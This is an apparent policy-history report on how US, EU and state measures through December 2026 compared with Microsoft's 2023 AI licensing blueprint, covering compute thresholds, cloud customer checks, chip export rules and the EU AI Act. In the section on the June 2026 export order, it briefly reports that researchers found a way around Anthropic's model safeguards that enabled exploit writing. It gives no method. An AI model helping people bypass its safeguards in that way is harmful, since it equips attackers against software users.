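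The program would be stricter than voluntary testing, but it would not be a licensing system. The bill requires developers to take part without requiring their models to pass. If the department found that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, it would give the developer a report and recommend safeguards, but the bill would not prevent the model's release. To block it, Congress would have to pass another law or the government would have to use some other power.

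The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing and outlines continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware, computing use and cloud services. The department would thus be studying Microsoft's idea of using datacenters as a control point, but the monitoring could go much further than the occasional reports of large training runs that Microsoft had suggested. The remedies could also go much further, since the department would have to consider options as drastic as nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely.

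The fixed threshold is a more immediate problem. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below it, so the program would not have covered them. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a law for it to take effect. Microsoft had wanted to move quickly from regulating models by compute to regulating them by capability, which this bill would make difficult. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who advocated lighter regulation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists that referral as the latest action.

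Hawley's complaint about Bing Chat led to a more direct proposal in October 2025, when he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages, but it would not require the companies to get a license.

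## Which parts governments adopted

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required either of the licenses Microsoft had proposed. Congress had not passed a licensing law, but two American administrations imposed some of the same duties through executive orders and export rules. Most of these measures were narrower than Microsoft's plan, and several didn't last.

It is hard to credit Microsoft with the ideas governments adopted. Some were already in official documents when the blueprint came out in May 2023, and others had several advocates at the time.

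### Reports on models, clusters and cloud customers

The US government started work on customer checks for cloud companies more than two years before the blueprint. In an order on malicious cyber activity, Trump (2021) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers could rent servers in the United States to attack targets there. Microsoft mainly extended this existing idea of KYC for the cloud to AI.

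President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the blueprint. The order (Federal Register, 2023) came much closer to what Microsoft had asked for.

| Who would report | What the government would learn | Nearest duty in Microsoft's May blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a large model | Current and planned training, who holds the weights, how the company protects them, and test results | Notice of large training runs, risk assessment and testing |
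| Owner of a large computing cluster | Where the cluster is and how powerful it is | Datacenter license |
| Cloud provider | Which foreign customers are training large models | Reports of any large training run |
| Foreign reseller of American cloud services | Who its foreign customers are | Know your customer |

The first two duties rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, and the Commerce Department began collecting developers' reports in early 2024. The other two needed new regulations. None of the four let the government refuse permission, so a developer that reported alarming test results could still release the model unless another law prevented it.

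Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold partly addressed what Smith had called a "conundrum," that a rule written for GPT-4 would not cover a small model with one dangerous capability. It applied only to biology, but it avoided lowering the threshold for all other models.

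The rule for cloud providers had a gap. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a foreign customer's training run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and also ran on a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed that takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Suppose a foreign company rented 40,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and used 40 percent of that speed on average:

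10²⁶ operations ÷ (40,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

The company could have trained a model above the first threshold in two and a half months, and its cloud provider would not have had to report it because the cluster was too slow. An American developer with the same chips would have had to report the model, because the second condition, on cluster speed, applied only to the cloud reports.

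The order cites earlier orders and statutes as its authority and does not name Microsoft's blueprint. *Cloud Wars*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes the order's customer checks as largely an extension of the 2021 requirements to foreign resellers. The reports on training runs look more like Microsoft's idea, but OpenAI and many researchers were also proposing ways for governments to track large models in 2023. This evidence does not show that the order's similarities to the plan came from Microsoft.

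### The cloud rule and Microsoft's objections

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a regulation to carry out both orders. Cloud providers would have to set up a Customer Identification Program, verify the identity of every foreign customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. According to the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, one purpose of the records was to help law enforcement agencies that asked for them.

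The department received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some commenters proposed other definitions of a "large AI model." Others warned that honest developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the identity checks, much as Dally had warned that buyers would turn to foreign chips. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of trade associations argued that the program would do little for national security and would draw effort away from measures that might work. They also feared that the reports on large models would make customers trust American cloud providers less.

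Microsoft filed its own comment on April 29, 2024. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and reduce the customer data providers would have to collect.

Microsoft had only ever proposed customer checks for high-risk or otherwise sensitive cases, whereas the department wanted to cover every foreign account, including a student's rented server. The targeted rule Microsoft asked for is therefore closer to the blueprint, although the request can look like a retreat from July 2023, when the company promised to support expanded KYC for AI services. A targeted rule would also have been much cheaper for Microsoft, which has many foreign customers, so its principles and its costs explain the comment equally well. The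 comment does show that Microsoft took part in the making of an official rule and tried to narrow the duty.

The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. In September 2024 it had also proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to file their reports every quarter, but it did not finish that rule either. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but Trump's 2021 order on identity checks remained, so the department could still have completed the identity-check half of the cloud rule.

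The best surviving example of a customer check is in the US conditions for selling advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department attached these conditions in January 2026, when it loosened its policy on sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a buyer in China must have rigorous KYC procedures to stop anyone on a US prohibited list, or with ties to a foreign military, from using the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exporter must describe those procedures to the department and list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

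A Chinese datacenter that buys these chips therefore has a more explicit duty to know its AI customers than Biden's order placed on an American one. This is also the duty the US government is least able to check, because its inspectors can't freely enter datacenters in China, and the Chinese government may pressure buyers to serve the customers the rule excludes.

### California and the Senate

California's legislature came closest to passing Microsoft's customer duty as a law. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that OpenAI lobbied against, was mainly about developers, but one clause covered anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

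- find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep records of its access and show them to the state attorney general on request; and
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The last item resembles the datacenter operator's part of Microsoft's safety brake, though it would have applied to any covered customer, not only one running a power grid. Like Microsoft's plan but unlike the federal measures, the clause also covered American customers. Its definition of a cluster repeats much of the wording of Biden's order, so the order is a more likely source than the blueprint.

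Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This objection concerned the bill's model thresholds and did not address its requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers. SB 53, the narrower law California adopted a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits the customer checks.

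In the US Senate, Romney and three colleagues published an outline in April 2024 with similar terms for companies that sold or rented computing. These companies would have had to vet customers, especially foreign ones, and the senators suggested using the reporting threshold from Biden's order. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act followed in December. The bill was meant to guard against the use of frontier models to make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, and it expired when that Congress ended.

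### Approved datacenters under the diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration adopted something like Smith's idea of exporting chips to licensed datacenters. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits on buying advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying them. The rule capped ordinary sales to most countries in the middle group at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s each through 2027.

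The Commerce Department could approve a company as a "validated end user," which let the company exceed its host country's limit and place chips in datacenters abroad without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the company had to meet security standards. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 15, 2026, as the date the baseline security obligations would have begun. The department had run a validated end-user program since 2007 and had opened it to datacenters in 2024, so this provision, too, had a precedent other than Smith's testimony.

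Even an approved company faced limits on where it could build. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could place no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group, such as India or Poland.

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the requirement for "certified, secure, and trusted datacenters" and the strict rules for their operators, and to give the Commerce Department enough resources to enforce them. But it wanted the numerical caps removed, because customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing. Microsoft predicted that these customers would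 turn to China.

Dally had made much the same argument in 2023, when Smith resisted it. Smith's position is still fairly consistent, since he had always wanted trusted companies to be allowed to sell abroad under conditions. It also suited Microsoft. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, a little under half of it outside the United States, and it could meet a security standard much more easily than it could move its customers to another country.

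Smith testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. His written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, still divided the technology into infrastructure, models and applications. He had used those layers in 2023 to explain which licenses the government should require, but now he used them to explain what it should support, including faster permits for datacenters, a better electricity grid and more training for electricians. He also asked for an export strategy that would protect national security and still assure other countries of a reliable supply.

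A few days later the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and the approvals Microsoft had wanted to keep ended along with the caps.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls barred them from buying, a gap Blumenthal raised in 2023. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

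A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrowed that position. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms. A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Datacenters that already served such companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

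The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

| Measure | What it limited | Equivalent in H100s |
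|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Size of a cluster that its owner need not report | About 101,000 |
| Diffusion rule | Ordinary sales to a country in the middle group through 2027 | About 50,000 |
| November 2026 rule | Computing a datacenter may provide to Chinese companies without affecting its chip supply | About 760 |

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore extends beyond frontier training and could apply to a datacenter that only runs finished models for a Chinese company with a fair number of users. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

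The rule handles divided training runs better than the 2023 order did, because it adds up the computing power of datacenters that share work over a network. An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, although the slow links between them would make it harder to train one large model.

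To comply with the rule, a supplier has to ask who a datacenter's customers are and who ultimately owns them, which are the first questions in Egan and Heim's KYC scheme. It doesn't have to ask what the customers are doing. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory count equally toward the 760 chips, while a criminal group based in Europe doesn't count at all. Microsoft's datacenter license would have depended on the security of the site and the danger of the model. It would also have applied to sites in the United States with only American customers, which the November rule doesn't cover.

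The rule favors American cloud companies, as Smith's proposal for licensed exports would have. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. Stan reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a datacenter in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

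The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits on chip shipments. It credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and does not connect the rule to Microsoft. The bureau was accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details might still change.

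In December 2026, it was too early to tell how well the rule worked. But the Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas datacenters. If that is right, datacenters are more of a control point than Dally allowed, though controlling them would delay new models rather than prevent them.

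### Model rules without a license

The EU's AI Act imposes most of the duties in Microsoft's proposed model license but does not require a license. A company that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

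The developer does not have to wait for permission to release a model. A regulator that disliked the test results could act only after the release, which would be too late for a model with published weights. On the other hand, a developer cannot blame a slow regulator for a delay, and a small company does not have to get through an approval process before selling anything.

The act does not require companies that only rent out computing to get a license or check their customers. It affects them indirectly, because a developer must secure both its model and the physical infrastructure the model runs on. A developer that uses another company's datacenter would have to require the necessary protections in its contract. This is the closest binding equivalent of "know your cloud," but the developer must judge the datacenter for itself, whereas Microsoft's proposal would have let it rely on a government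 license.

Microsoft was not the source of these rules. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, and Microsoft later lobbied to loosen it.

### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

The US government came closest to licensing a model in June 2026, when it used export law against Anthropic. On June 12, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter covered exports of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports said researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said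 it could not block only foreigners on short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

On June 26 the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter, excerpted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also records Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30.

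Mayer Brown considered the legal basis weak. The department had never treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and three of its advisory opinions suggested it was not one. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

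S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Critics said the result looked like a licensing regime without legislation, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). They had a point, because for 18 days Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer a finished model, and permission came first for vetted organizations and then for everyone. Microsoft's blueprint allowed for a similar range of outcomes, but the developer would have tested the model and applied to a regulator with expert staff before release. In Anthropic's case, the government acted after the launch, on a report from another company, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. An executive order of June 2 had set up a review of new models before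 release, but it was voluntary, and the government had not said which models it would examine next or who counted as a trusted partner.

In an interview that July, Smith said that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation," but that the country already had regulation, without transparent or complete rules (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). By his account, the government had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and used export law only when the company refused. He wanted rules that were not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch to do what's needed."

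That is much vaguer than the plan Smith took to the Senate in 2023, which at least said who should test a model and when. It is also the complaint of a company that sells AI worldwide. Smith told the interviewer that people would not buy American products unless they were sure of a continued supply, which is hard to promise when an unexplained order can turn off a model overnight. A license could provide some of that certainty, but only if the law stated the grounds for refusing one. Microsoft's blueprint had not stated them either.

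The diffusion rule had created an export category for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolished this category, which left the department with no general category for weights. In June the department had claimed power over two particular models without saying what made a model subject to control. Mayer Brown had suggested that the department publish technical criteria, so that developers would know in advance when a model would cause concern.

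The White House took a voluntary approach instead. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Microsoft was not among the six. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors would start work before anyone had decided what they should check.

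The accord is closer to the lighter system that Stanford HAI recommended in 2023 than to Microsoft's license. An outside auditor may find a serious problem that the company missed, and six competitors hiring auditors at once could help create the auditing profession that any licensing system would need. But the company chooses the auditor and can release the model whatever the audit finds.

### Each element in December 2026

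The table also includes the infrastructure rules that came closest to the blueprint's safety brakes and the labeling laws that came closest to its duty to "know your content."

| Element of Microsoft's plan | Nearest official measure | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | EU AI Act; Biden's 2023 order | Yes | EU duty in force; US order revoked in January 2025 |
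| License to release a model | EU AI Act's duties for developers, without a license | Yes | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| Government control over a release | US export-control letter to Anthropic | Yes, for one company | Lifted on June 30, 2026 |
| Outside testing | White House accord | No | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
| Datacenter license | US rule on chips in datacenters that serve Chinese companies | Yes | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment |
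| Approved datacenters abroad | Diffusion rule | Never enforced | Mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Know your cloud | EU duty to secure a model's physical infrastructure | Yes, for developers | In force |
| Know your customer, in the US cloud | Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal | No | Not finalized under Biden; basis for its AI reports revoked |
| Know your customer, abroad | Conditions on chip sales to China | Yes, for those sales | Adopted in January 2026 |
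| Customer checks and shutdown by cluster operators | California's SB 1047 | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Safety brake for infrastructure | Montana's Right to Compute Act, which requires only a risk policy | Yes | In force |
| Labels on AI-made content | EU AI Act; California's AI Transparency Act | Yes | Both set to apply from August 2, 2026, with more time proposed for some systems in the EU |
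| New AI regulator | European Commission's AI Office | Yes | Operating; no US equivalent with licensing powers |
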